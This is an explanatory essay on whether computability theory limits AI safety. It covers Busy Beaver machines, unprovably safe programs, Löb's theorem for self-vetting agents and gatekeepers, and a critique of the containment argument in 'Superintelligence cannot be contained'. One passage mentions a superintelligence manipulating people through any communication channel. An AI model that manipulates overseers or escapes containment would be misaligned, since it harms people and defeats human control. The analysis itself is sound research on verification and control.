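The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* had already used these five-state machines, which come from the Busy Beaver problem, to show how hard it would be in practice to determine whether an AI will harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 that researchers believed, but had not proved, would never halt. They reason that because these machines are much simpler than everyday AI algorithms, inspecting a superintelligent machine for harmful behaviour must be harder still.

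The figure came from Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, whose 2003 program had left 43 machines unsettled. All of them are now settled, and Georgiev co-wrote the 2025 paper. Only eight of the 43 needed individual proofs. Georgiev had marked the other five machines with individual proofs as easy to prove by hand.

The 2021 journal version of the containment paper keeps the passage almost unchanged, which was reasonable because the verified proof was still three years away. Alfonseca and colleagues added that the problem can be decided for any given $n$, though the algorithm must become more complex without limit as $n$ grows. They also explain that the halting problem means only that not every program's halting can be predicted, not that no program's can. Both additions are correct, and they make it harder to read the 40 machines as examples of something mathematics could never settle.

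Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that size only limits how hard the worst program of that size can be, so a particular large program may be easy. A machine with a million states that moves right forever is trivial, while Skelet #17 has only five states and took years to settle. Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that a superintelligent AI is unlikely to be one of the easy cases. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people build AI systems and doesn't follow from the number of states.

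### Why undecidability survives

None of this contradicts the undecidability of halting, since a finite list of machines always has a correct table of answers. The work was in proving which table was correct. Now that people know $S(5)$, a simple algorithm can decide whether any five-state machine started on zeros halts. It runs the machine for 47,176,870 steps and, if the machine hasn't halted by then, answers that it never will.

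The same approach works for every number of states, provided one knows the right number of steps. Write $D(A,n)$ for "algorithm $A$ correctly decides halting for every $n$-state machine started on zeros". Then

$$\forall n\ \exists A\ \ D(A,n) \quad\text{is true, but}\quad \exists A\ \forall n\ \ D(A,n) \quad\text{is false.}$$

For each $n$, one suitable algorithm has $S(n)$ written into it, but a single algorithm for all $n$ would have to compute $S(n)$ for every $n$, which no algorithm can do. The five-state proof therefore gives no general method for six states, although many of its techniques still help there.

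### Six states and the Antihydra

The contributors have not finished the six-state case. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* page reports 608 unsettled machines on October 30, 2026, or 1,303 when counting separately those whose answers are known to follow from one another. By the first count, the wiki's dated lists show 1,416 on November 28, 2025, so the number fell by more than half in eleven months. AI systems have helped much more with these machines than they did with the five-state ones.

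Some of the remaining machines look very hard. The best known is the Antihydra, whose behaviour comes down to a question about whole numbers. Start from 8 and keep applying the rule

$$H(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{3x}{2} & \text{if } x \text{ is even},\\[2pt] \tfrac{3x-1}{2} & \text{if } x \text{ is odd}.\end{cases}$$

The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. The machine halts if at some point there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is notoriously hard to prove.

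Almost everyone who has studied the Antihydra expects it to run forever. To see why, imagine a score that rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd number. The machine halts if the score goes below zero. Suppose even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails. Let $p$ be the chance that the score ever drops one point below its present level. Half the time this happens at once, and otherwise the score rises by 2 and has to drop three points, so

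$$p = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 p^3.$$

The relevant solution is $p = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2$, about 0.62. The chance of losing a lead of $N$ points is roughly $p^N$, and the lead already exceeds a billion. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance of halting at about $10^{-224{,}394{,}395}$.

This is strong evidence but not a proof, because the rule fixes every number in the sequence, so none of them is random. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad model of this kind can predict with certainty that a machine will halt even though people have proved that it won't.

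### A hard proof and no proof

Nobody has proved whether the Antihydra halts, but nobody has shown that a proof is impossible either. The lack of a known proof reflects only the efforts made so far, and it can change, as it did for Georgiev's 43 machines. Showing that no proof exists in ZFC would take a separate argument, which mathematicians have for some much larger machines but not for the Antihydra. If the Antihydra does halt, a proof exists, because a complete record of its run would be one, even if that record were far too long to write down.

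An UNKNOWN answer also does not show that no proof exists. It means only that a particular decider failed within its particular time and memory limits. None of the deciders settled Skelet #17, yet it had a proof.

Whether a safety proof is hard to find or impossible may make no difference to someone who has to decide this year whether to run a program, but it does affect what to do next. If the proof is hard to find, more work or a better method may produce it. If the program's safety cannot be proved in a given theory, more searching within that theory is useless, and the options are to accept stronger axioms or write a different program.

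Past predictions in this field also suggest caution about declaring a proof out of reach. A case that Radó considered hopeless took 20 years to settle, and a proof that Brady said would never be found came 34 years later. Blanchard and colleagues end their discussion by predicting, with obvious irony, that nobody will ever prove the value of $S(6)$.

### A trained neural network

Trained neural networks are closer to modern AI than Turing machines are, and they too are programs that nobody wrote by hand to be readable. One much-studied example is the set of networks trained for ACAS Xu, a system that gives aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. The networks imitate the system's large lookup table using less memory.

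The ACAS Xu test set in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) contains 45 such networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and produces five scores, one for each possible turn advisory.

A network of this kind can be checked completely, even though it has infinitely many possible inputs if we treat them as exact real numbers. Each neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Once we fix which neurons pass their numbers on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check against a property stated in linear inequalities. There are at most $2^{300}$ such patterns, so whether the network has the property is decidable. But $2^{300}$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, too many to check one by one, so practical tools have to rule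 out huge numbers of patterns at once. The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how engineers guaranteed that one part of ACAS Xu agrees with the lookup table on every input in its operating range. They divided the inputs into boxes and used a verification tool to check whether all the advice the network could give in each box was consistent with the table. The system stores the boxes where it could not rely on the network. In flight, it uses the table for inputs in a stored box and the network for all other inputs.

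The combined system is guaranteed to agree with the table everywhere. For inputs outside the stored boxes, the guarantee applies to the trained network itself. Inside them, where the engineers could not show that the network was right, they replaced its answer with one they already trusted, which resembles adding a filter to the valve program.

The proof covers only agreement with the table, so it doesn't show that the aircraft will avoid collisions unless the table's advice is good enough to ensure this. The method also requires a complete table of correct answers. Nobody has such a table for what a general-purpose AI system should write or do, but this isn't because of Rice's theorem.

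## Can a safe program lack a proof of safety?

All the five-state machines turned out to have proofs, but for any sound theory that includes basic arithmetic, there is a safe program that the theory cannot prove safe. This follows from Rice's theorem in a few lines, but it sounds much like the false claim that nobody can prove any program safe.

### From Rice's theorem to an unprovable safe program

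Under the valve property, a program is safe if it never returns OPEN. Let $F$ be a sound theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that includes basic arithmetic and can express statements about programs. Suppose that for every program $p$, $F$ proved either "$p$ is safe" or "$p$ is not safe". Then, as in Poonen's argument about families of questions, we could decide whether any program is safe by listing the proofs of $F$ until one of the two statements appeared. The search would always end, because one of the two proofs would exist, and the answer would be right, because $F$ proves only truths. This procedure would be a general verifier, which Rice's theorem rules out. So for at least one program, $p_F$, $F$ proves neither statement.

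This program must in fact be safe. If it were unsafe, it would return OPEN on some input after a finite number of steps. A written record of those steps is a proof that $p_F$ is unsafe, and any theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce it. $F$ would then prove "$p_F$ is not safe", but it proves no such thing. In symbols,

$$\forall F\ \exists p\ \ \big(\mathrm{Safe}(p)\ \text{ and }\ F \nvdash \mathrm{Safe}(p)\big),$$

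where $F$ ranges over sound theories with basic arithmetic. The misreading replaces "there is a program" with "for every program".

### A program that searches for a contradiction

The argument so far shows that $p_F$ exists but does not construct it. The standard example for ZFC is a program $C$ that lists the proofs in ZFC one by one and returns OPEN if it reaches a proof that $0 = 1$. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including $0 = 1$, so $C$ is safe exactly when ZFC is consistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent.

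Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* (2016) why ZFC cannot prove $C$ safe. Such a proof would amount to a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that consistency alone does not rule out ZFC wrongly proving that $C$ is *unsafe*. A consistent theory can prove that a contradiction appears somewhere in its list of proofs even though none does. A sound theory cannot prove this, because the statement is false. So if ZFC is consistent, it has no proof that $C$ is safe, and if it is also sound, it has no proof that $C$ is unsafe either.

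### Why a theory cannot prove its own consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem has a short proof that uses a program, and that program is another example of one that is safe but can't be proved safe. defuse.ca's *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines* uses a machine that halts if it finds a proof that it never halts. The version here uses the valve instead.

Let $M$ be a program that takes the text of a program $X$ as input. $M$ lists the proofs in $F$ and returns OPEN if it finds a proof that $X$ never returns OPEN when given its own text. We now run $M$ on its own text.

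1. Suppose $F$ proves that $M$ never returns OPEN on this input. Then $M$ finds the proof and returns OPEN. That run is finite, so $F$ also proves that $M$ does return OPEN. $F$ is therefore inconsistent.
2. It follows that if $F$ is consistent, it contains no such proof, and $M$ searches forever without opening the valve.
3. The reasoning in steps 1 and 2 is elementary enough to carry out inside $F$. So $F$ proves "if $F$ is consistent, then $M$ never returns OPEN on its own text".
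4. If $F$ also proved "$F$ is consistent", it would prove that $M$ never returns OPEN. By step 1, $F$ would then be inconsistent.

So a consistent $F$ cannot prove its own consistency or that $M$ leaves the valve alone. Step 2 still gives anyone who thinks $F$ is consistent a good reason to believe that $M$ leaves the valve alone.

### Programs that must eventually answer

An unsettled program has to be safe only because the valve property requires that something never happen, so any violation occurs within a finite run. By contrast, a program violates "answers on every input" by running forever on some input, and no finite record of a run shows that it will never stop. If a theory leaves this property unsettled, the program may have it or lack it.

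Changing $C$ to return 0 when it finds a contradiction gives a program that lacks it. If ZFC is sound, the new program never returns a value. But ZFC cannot prove this, because it would again be proving its own consistency.

Goodstein's theorem, which Aaronson mentions as a natural statement that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, gives a program with the property. The program takes a whole number and writes it in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. It replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. Then it writes the result in base 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4, subtracts 1, and so on until it reaches 0. From 3 the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has about 121 million digits.

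Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the program halts from every starting number, and ZFC is strong enough for the proof. Peano arithmetic is not, although it can prove that the program halts from any particular starting number, because a finite run is a proof. Writing PA for Peano arithmetic and $\mathrm{Halts}(n)$ for "the program halts from $n$",

$$\forall n\ \ \big(\mathrm{PA} \vdash \mathrm{Halts}(n)\big) \quad\text{is true, but}\quad \mathrm{PA} \vdash \forall n\ \mathrm{Halts}(n) \quad\text{is false.}$$

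In the first statement each number can have its own proof, while the second requires one proof for all of them.

Adding a deadline removes the difference between the two kinds of property. A program can violate "answers every input within a million steps" only in a finite run, which a sound theory could check to prove the violation. So if the theory can neither prove nor disprove that a program meets the deadline, the program does meet it.

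### How small can an unprovable program be?

$C$ is easy to describe in English, but a Turing machine that does the same job has to encode logic and set theory in its table of states. In his thesis, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), MIT student Adam Yedidia produced the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. It had 340,943 states. By May 2016 he and Scott Aaronson had reduced it to 7,910, largely by having the machine write a higher-level program on its tape and then interpret it.

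Since then others have made the machines much smaller. These are some of the entries in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, which had a record of 215 states in early November 2026:

| States | Date | Discoverer | Computer-checked proof |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none listed |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none listed |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | none listed |
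| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none listed |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none listed |
| 335 | October 11, 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none listed |
| 254 | October 13, 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | Rocq |
| 230 | October 19, 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | Rocq |
| 215 | October 21, 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq |

The contributors used AI models to write all three Rocq proofs. Before that, the records depended on intricate code that nobody had formally verified. When the record was 432 states, Ligocki and House thought the newer machines were about as believable as Riebel's, but warned that minor bugs could affect any of them. The 7,910-state machine also relies on a result for which the logician Harvey Friedman has not published a proof. It tests a statement about graphs that he says ZFC cannot prove, whereas the later machines search directly for a contradiction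 in set theory.

The Rocq proofs verify that the machine halts exactly when set theory is inconsistent, but none of them shows that it runs forever. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot prove that the machine runs forever if set theory is consistent.

A machine can save states by using fewer axioms. Wade's machine leaves out two of ZFC's axioms, regularity and choice. Ligocki and House explain that this is harmless because any contradiction in ZFC can be turned into a contradiction in the smaller system. The smaller system is therefore consistent exactly when ZFC is. The 230-state machine goes further, with a system that seems to have just one axiom schema (a template that generates infinitely many axioms), according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the mathematics forum Mathstodon.

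ZFC can settle every machine with up to five states but not every machine with 215, so the smallest number of states at which it fails is between 6 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that this number is at most 20. The table for a 215-state machine has 430 entries and would fit on a few pages, so a program that ZFC can't settle need not be long. Such programs could still be very rare. In 2016 Aaronson thought that nobody trying random programs would ever come across one that searches ZFC for contradictions.

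Running these machines gives almost no evidence about whether they ever halt. Aaronson reports that the 2016 machines had not halted after a day or so, but a machine that his and Yedidia's software produced to test whether all perfect squares are less than 5 took over an hour to find the counterexample, 9.

### A stronger theory can supply the proof

A program whose safety is unprovable in one theory can be easy to prove safe in another. In November 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a machine with 192 states that halts exactly when New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. New Foundations is no stronger than a fragment of ZFC whose consistency ZFC can prove, so ZFC proves that the machine runs forever, and the machine is not a new record for ZFC. New Foundations, if consistent, cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

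The logic of the proof assistant Lean is stronger than ZFC and can likewise prove $C$ safe. *CIC + EM $\vdash$ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof in that logic that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is consistent. It has long been known that if ZF is consistent, so is ZFC. Carneiro's proof uses none of Lean's extra axioms, only the principle that every statement is either true or false.

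This proof is not very convincing to someone who doubts ZFC. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) write in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's full logic proves exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic (statements about whole numbers and sets of them) as ZFC plus the axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that even one exists. Anyone who doubts ZFC has at least as much reason to doubt ZFC with more axioms. Lean's logic, if consistent, also cannot prove that a program searching it for a contradiction will never find one. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC plus a much stronger axiom about large infinities.

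Adding "$p$ is safe" to $F$ as an axiom gives no evidence that $p$ is safe. If $p$ is unsafe, $F$ already proves that $p$ returns OPEN, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent and proves every program safe, including `return OPEN`.

For $C$, though, a better argument is that a company has no more reason to fear it than to fear a program that ZFC proves never returns OPEN. If ZFC is inconsistent, that proof shows nothing, since ZFC would prove the same about `return OPEN`. If ZFC is consistent, the proof can be trusted, because if the program did return OPEN, ZFC would prove that too and so contradict itself. A company that trusts the proof is therefore already relying on the consistency of ZFC, which is the same condition that makes $C$ safe.

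### Could a real AI system fall in this gap?

A safe program on a computer with a fixed amount of memory always has a proof of safety, at least for properties like "never returns OPEN". The computer has finitely many configurations, even if people type into it forever, so one can list every configuration it could reach from its initial one with any sequence of inputs. If none of them returns OPEN, the complete list is a proof of safety, and Peano arithmetic can express it.

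The list may be too long to write out. One gigabyte of memory has $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible configurations, so nobody will ever produce such a proof for a large AI system by brute force. But the obstacle is the proof's length, and a shorter proof may exist.

Engineers usually reason about software as if memory were unlimited, because this often makes proofs shorter. The idealized program can then be safe without the theory being able to prove it, even though the theory can settle whether the physical machine that runs it is safe. This requires the program's safety to depend on something the theory cannot prove. The known examples depend on the consistency of a theory or on computations that take extraordinarily long to finish. It is hard to see why an AI system that answers medical questions or writes code would depend on either, but that doesn't prove it wouldn't, and nobody has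 a general test for whether a theory can settle a given program's safety.

There is one fairly natural design that does fall in the gap: a system that has to vouch for its own proofs.

### A gatekeeper that trusts its own theory

Suppose an AI system writes programs, and a gatekeeper program decides whether to run them. The gatekeeper takes a program, a proposed proof and an input. If the proof is valid in $F$ and proves that the program never returns OPEN, the gatekeeper runs the program on the input and returns the result. Otherwise it returns 0.

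If $F$ is consistent, the gatekeeper is safe, because $F$ then proves a program safe only when it is. But $F$ cannot prove the gatekeeper safe. Suppose it did. If someone submitted `return OPEN` with a valid proof in $F$ that it is safe, the gatekeeper would run it and open the valve. So $F$ could prove from the gatekeeper's safety that no such proof exists. An inconsistent theory contains a proof of everything, so $F$ would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that.

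Martin Löb proved the general result behind this in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, if $F$ proves "if $F$ proves $A$, then $A$ is true", then $F$ already proves $A$. It follows from Gödel's theorem:

1. Suppose $F$ proves "if $F$ proves $A$, then $A$".
2. Add "not $A$" to $F$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that $F$ does not prove $A$.
3. $F$ fails to prove $A$ exactly when $F$ together with "not $A$" is consistent. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
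4. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. This means that $F$ proves $A$.

If $F$ proves a program safe, then $F$ also trivially proves the statement "if $F$ proves this program safe, then it is safe". The gatekeeper needs $F$ to prove this statement for all programs at once, including those that $F$ does not prove safe, and Löb's theorem shows that a consistent $F$ cannot do so.

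Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff brought this problem into AI safety research with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action serves its goal. If the agent wants to build a successor that works the same way, it cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, so it has to rely on the principle that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving this principle if both use the same theory. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but the theories would keep getting weaker over many generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated this as an obstacle to overcome and proposed several partial solutions, but did not claim that it made safe agents impossible.

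A designer can easily avoid this obstacle and get a proof that the gatekeeper is safe by changing its design. One option is to have the gatekeeper accept only proofs in Peano arithmetic, and to prove the gatekeeper itself safe in ZFC, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The gatekeeper then rejects any program whose safety proof needs more than Peano arithmetic. Another option is to have the gatekeeper replace any OPEN with 0 before returning a result, which makes its safety obvious whatever the theory proves.

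### What an accurate AI system cannot answer

An AI system that judges programs might not use a formal theory at all. Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California showed that a similar limit applies to it anyway. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system cannot have all three of the properties in the title, as they define them. The version for FORC 2026, a computer science conference, renames two of the properties. In Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, the definitions are:

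- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know". (In 2025 this was "safe".)
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it. (In 2025 this was "AGI", artificial general intelligence.)

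The simplest case concerns halting. Let $A$ be an accurate system that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. We can write a program that uses $A$ to check whether that same program always halts. If the answer is yes, the program loops forever. If $A$ gives any other answer, the program stops at once.

Answering "it always halts" would make that answer false. Since $A$ is accurate, it never gives that answer, so the program halts. People who trust $A$ can conclude from this that the program halts, but $A$ can never output that conclusion. A more careful construction covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish.

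In 2025 Panigrahy and Sharan expected the result to extend to other semantic properties, and the 2026 version proves this. One such property is whether a program ever enters a state that someone has defined as harmful. Here $A$ must always finish. It must also never enter a harmful state itself, because any program that ran $A$ would then be harmful too.

The quantifiers are in the same order as in Rice's theorem. For every accurate system there is a program it cannot judge, and that program is built from the system itself. Panigrahy and Sharan note that one could train a new system to judge this program, but there would then be another program that the new system could not judge.

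The 2025 title could easily mislead someone who read nothing else. "Safe" there means "never makes a false claim", and the theorem does not prevent people from proving that a system is safe in this sense. The argument even depends on people assuming that the system is safe. The definition of AGI is also so strict that failing on one contrived program disqualifies a system that solves every other problem humans can solve.

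People have the same weakness. A program could phone a particular inspector, ask whether it will halt, and run forever if the inspector says yes. An inspector who is never wrong cannot say yes, but a colleague who trusts the inspector can. The difference comes from who has to give the answer, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. $A$ can still correctly state "if I am accurate, this program halts", much as ZFC proves "if ZFC is consistent, $C$ is safe".

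One of their results does apply to computers with limited memory and time. For any accurate, deterministic system and any number of steps $T$, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within $T$ steps, yet the system must output "don't know" if the system itself runs for no more than $T - c$ steps, where $c$ is a small constant. The program runs the system to check whether the program will run for more than $T$ steps, and halts as soon as the system outputs "yes". A quick "yes" would therefore be wrong. The question can be decided by running the program for $T$ steps, and the system cannot settle it much faster than that. An outsider who trusts the system to be accurate needs only a few lines of reasoning.

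The limit remains even when some error is allowed. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that give probabilities and must be within 0.25 of the truth whenever they answer. For each such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs which call the AI system judging them may not be far-fetched once such systems are used for everything. That seems right, since an AI model may well have to review software that uses the same model. But the proof needs a program that gets the reviewer's verdict on itself and then does the opposite, and a reviewer can answer "don't know" to such a program and refuse to approve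 it.

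## Does the argument work for an AI that can run any program?

If an AI can run any program, checking that one AI might be as hard as checking all programs. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the best-known attempt to derive a limit on AI safety from computability theory, relies on this idea. It appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, when it received wide press coverage. Its six authors saw that a theorem about all programs does not automatically apply to one machine, so they added the assumption that the AI can run any program.

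### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of ways to control a superintelligence, a machine smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Some methods limit what the machine can do, for example by isolating it from the outside world. Others are meant to give it good goals. In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that isolation works perfectly, so experts can study the machine before deciding whether to let it out, and ask whether the experts could be sure of judging it correctly.

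Alfonseca and colleagues describe the machine as a program $R$ that takes the state of the world, $D$, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They split the problem in two. The *harming problem* is to determine whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm humans. The *control problem* is to allow the run if it is harmless and disable it otherwise. They assume an exact definition of harm, setting aside a serious difficulty to concentrate on computation.

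Theorem 1 is that the harming problem is undecidable. The proof is the reduction from the halting problem used earlier for the valve, with a program called HaltHarm that runs a Turing machine $T$ on an input $I$ and then harms humans. But there is one difference from the valve proof. That proof wrote a new program for every case, whereas HaltHarm is a single program that receives $T$ and $I$ as its input. With $R$ fixed as HaltHarm, the result is

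$$\neg\,\exists V\ \forall D\ \ (V \text{ correctly answers whether } R \text{ does harm on } D).$$

There can be a single program for which no algorithm correctly sorts all inputs into harmful and harmless ones, so it is not enough to reply that undecidability is only about collections of programs.

### From every program to one machine

HaltHarm is not intelligent, so Theorem 1 doesn't yet apply to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this and introduce Assumption 2, which has three parts:

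- $R$ must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from a description of it.
- $D$ includes the inputs that a universal Turing machine can execute.
- The programming language of $R$ includes a command, HarmHumans(), that hurts people and always finishes.

They then conclude, as Corollary 3, that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no algorithm solves it.

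Alfonseca and colleagues justify the assumption by describing $R$ and $D$ as "arbitrarily complex". A particular program has a definite length, so this phrase better suits a family of programs, which can have members above any given level of complexity. The first part of the assumption has a better justification. A machine that can do any intellectual work people can do should at least be able to follow a list of instructions step by step, and with unlimited memory that is enough to run any program. People can do this too, and Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and an eraser is in effect a universal machine.

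Assumption 2 makes the argument more than a slip of wording. If a superintelligence in some sense contains all programs, the undecidability of questions about all programs may also apply to questions about the superintelligence. Whether it does depends on the question.

### One input or every input

For a fixed machine $R$, there are two questions about harm that are easy to confuse:

1. Given an input $D$, does $R$ do harm on $D$?
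2. Is there any input at all on which $R$ does harm?

The first question has infinitely many cases, one for each $D$. If $R$ can be made to behave like HaltHarm, no algorithm answers all of them correctly. This is the strongest version of the argument. A deployed AI system meets an open-ended series of situations, and no controller could predict the outcome of every one without ever being wrong or declining to answer.

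The second question has only one case, so it cannot be undecidable. A proof that the machine is safe would have to prove the sentence

$$\forall D\ \ \neg\,\mathrm{Harm}(R,D),$$

which means that $R$ does no harm on any input. Under Assumption 2, this sentence appears to be simply false. If $R$ carries out any program it receives, and programs can contain HarmHumans(), then someone can give it a program with HarmHumans() as its only instruction. The machine finishes this program in a finite time and people come to harm. A record of that run proves that the machine is unsafe. Nobody needs computability theory to see the danger in a machine that will obey any instruction, including an instruction to hurt people.

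A weaker reading of the assumption is that $R$ can simulate any program and its language includes a harmful operation, but $R$ does not perform that operation just because an input tells it to. The sentence might then be true, but the ability to run any program would no longer make harm hard to predict. The undecidability of halting carries over only if the machine's harmful act depends on what the simulated program does. For example, a mathematician can trace a Turing machine by hand without making any harmful act depend on whether it halts.

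If ZFC is consistent, some universal programs are safe but can't be proved safe in ZFC. For example, a program could run any harmless computation it receives while searching for a contradiction in ZFC, and do harm if it found one. Its safety is unprovable because of the search. The program $C$ from the previous section does the same search, and its safety is also unprovable even though it can't run other programs.

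### An interpreter that never sends a packet

An *interpreter* is a program that reads the text of another program and carries out its instructions. An interpreter might run a very small language that works on a row of memory cells, each holding a whole number. The language has six instructions: move one cell to the right, move one cell to the left, add 1 to the current cell, subtract 1 from it, jump forward if it holds 0, and jump back if it does not. With unlimited memory, these instructions can compute anything a Turing machine can.

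Suppose the forbidden act is to send a packet, a unit of data, over a network. The interpreter's code contains no command that does this. To prove that it never sends a packet, whatever program it runs, we use induction on the number of steps:

1. After zero steps, the interpreter has sent no packets.
2. Suppose it has sent none after $n$ steps. Its next step carries out one of the six instructions, each of which changes only a memory cell, the position in memory or the position in the program. So it has still sent none after $n+1$ steps.
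3. It therefore never sends one, however long it runs.

This short proof covers every program in the language. One of those programs simulates the Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine that nobody has proved either halts or runs forever. The proof shows that the interpreter won't send a packet while running this program, even though we don't know whether the run will ever finish.

Now add a seventh instruction that sends a packet. The two interpreters differ as follows:

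| Question | Six instructions | Seven instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Given a program, does the interpreter halt on it? | undecidable | undecidable |
| Given a program, does the interpreter send a packet while running it? | decidable: always no | undecidable |
| Is there any program that makes the interpreter send a packet? | no, with a short proof | yes, with a short proof |

Both interpreters are universal. The second row differs because the seven-instruction language can express "run this program, then send a packet". The last row has a short proof in both columns, so universality alone does not prevent a proof of safety.

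The proof of Theorem 1 works only if running $T$ is harmless, so the theorem itself relies on a guarantee like the one for the six-instruction interpreter. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly claim that running any Turing machine on any input is harmless, even when nobody can predict whether it will halt.

One could fairly object that an AI without a network connection would be of little use. Alfonseca and colleagues note that complete isolation would forgo the enormous benefits of a superintelligence, while any communication might let it manipulate people. They cite an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that even an AI that only answers questions could do this. So requiring that an AI "never sends a packet" may be impractical and still not keep people safe.

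A less strict design gives the interpreter a network instruction that does nothing unless the destination is on a fixed list. With one more case, the proof shows that the interpreter contacts only the listed addresses, whatever program it runs. It does not show that the messages are harmless. Proving that would require a formal definition of a harmful message, and none of the interpreters provides one.

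### What it means to contain a machine

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". This is stricter than the ordinary meaning of containment, which only requires stopping a dangerous machine from doing harm. A strategy that disabled every run would protect everyone but would not meet their definition, because it would also block harmless runs.

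Theorem 1 therefore rules out perfect sorting but does not rule out preventing harm. A sound checker could, for example, refuse every program whose text contains HarmHumans(), provided that the language has no other way to perform the operation. It would wrongly refuse HaltHarm with a machine $T$ that never halts. This may be a serious drawback if the checker refuses most useful work, but the theorem does not establish how often that would happen.

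Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that a solution to the harming problem has to simulate the machine in isolation, because the check itself must not harm anyone. This doesn't follow, since a checker can analyse a program without running it, as in the induction for the interpreter. They repeat the claim in the abstract, where they write that strict containment "requires simulations". Theorem 1 doesn't depend on this claim, because its proof covers all algorithms, including those that don't simulate anything.

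*We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release for the journal article, also mentions simulation. Iyad Rahwan, one of the article's six authors, warns there that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, leaving people unsure whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. This could happen with a badly designed checker, but a simple fix is to keep the AI switched off until the checker approves the run, and to treat no answer by a deadline as a refusal.

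The journal article concludes from its main argument that, at best, we must accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is true of a checker that must answer "yes" or "no" for every program, but not of one that may answer "don't know".

### Is a useful superintelligence too general to verify?

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify software, but say that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They expect a superintelligence to be written in a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think such machines would need these features to address epidemics, poverty and climate change, and conclude that restricting the class of programs cannot help.

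This is a reasonable argument about engineering, but it does not follow from Theorem 1. A general-purpose language can express programs that are very hard to verify, but it can also express `return 0`, so the choice of language alone does not tell us how hard a particular program is to verify. The number of possible inputs does not tell us either, since the proof about the interpreter covers infinitely many. The difficulty is that nobody has a precise definition of "does not harm humans" for a machine that acts throughout the world, or a method for proving that such a machine meets it. Alfonseca and colleagues refer to the limits of *available* verification techniques, which may improve.

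In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* after seeing press reports that made safe AI sound mathematically impossible. The response points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. As an analogy, it notes that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. It also gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, whose behaviour is easy to predict.

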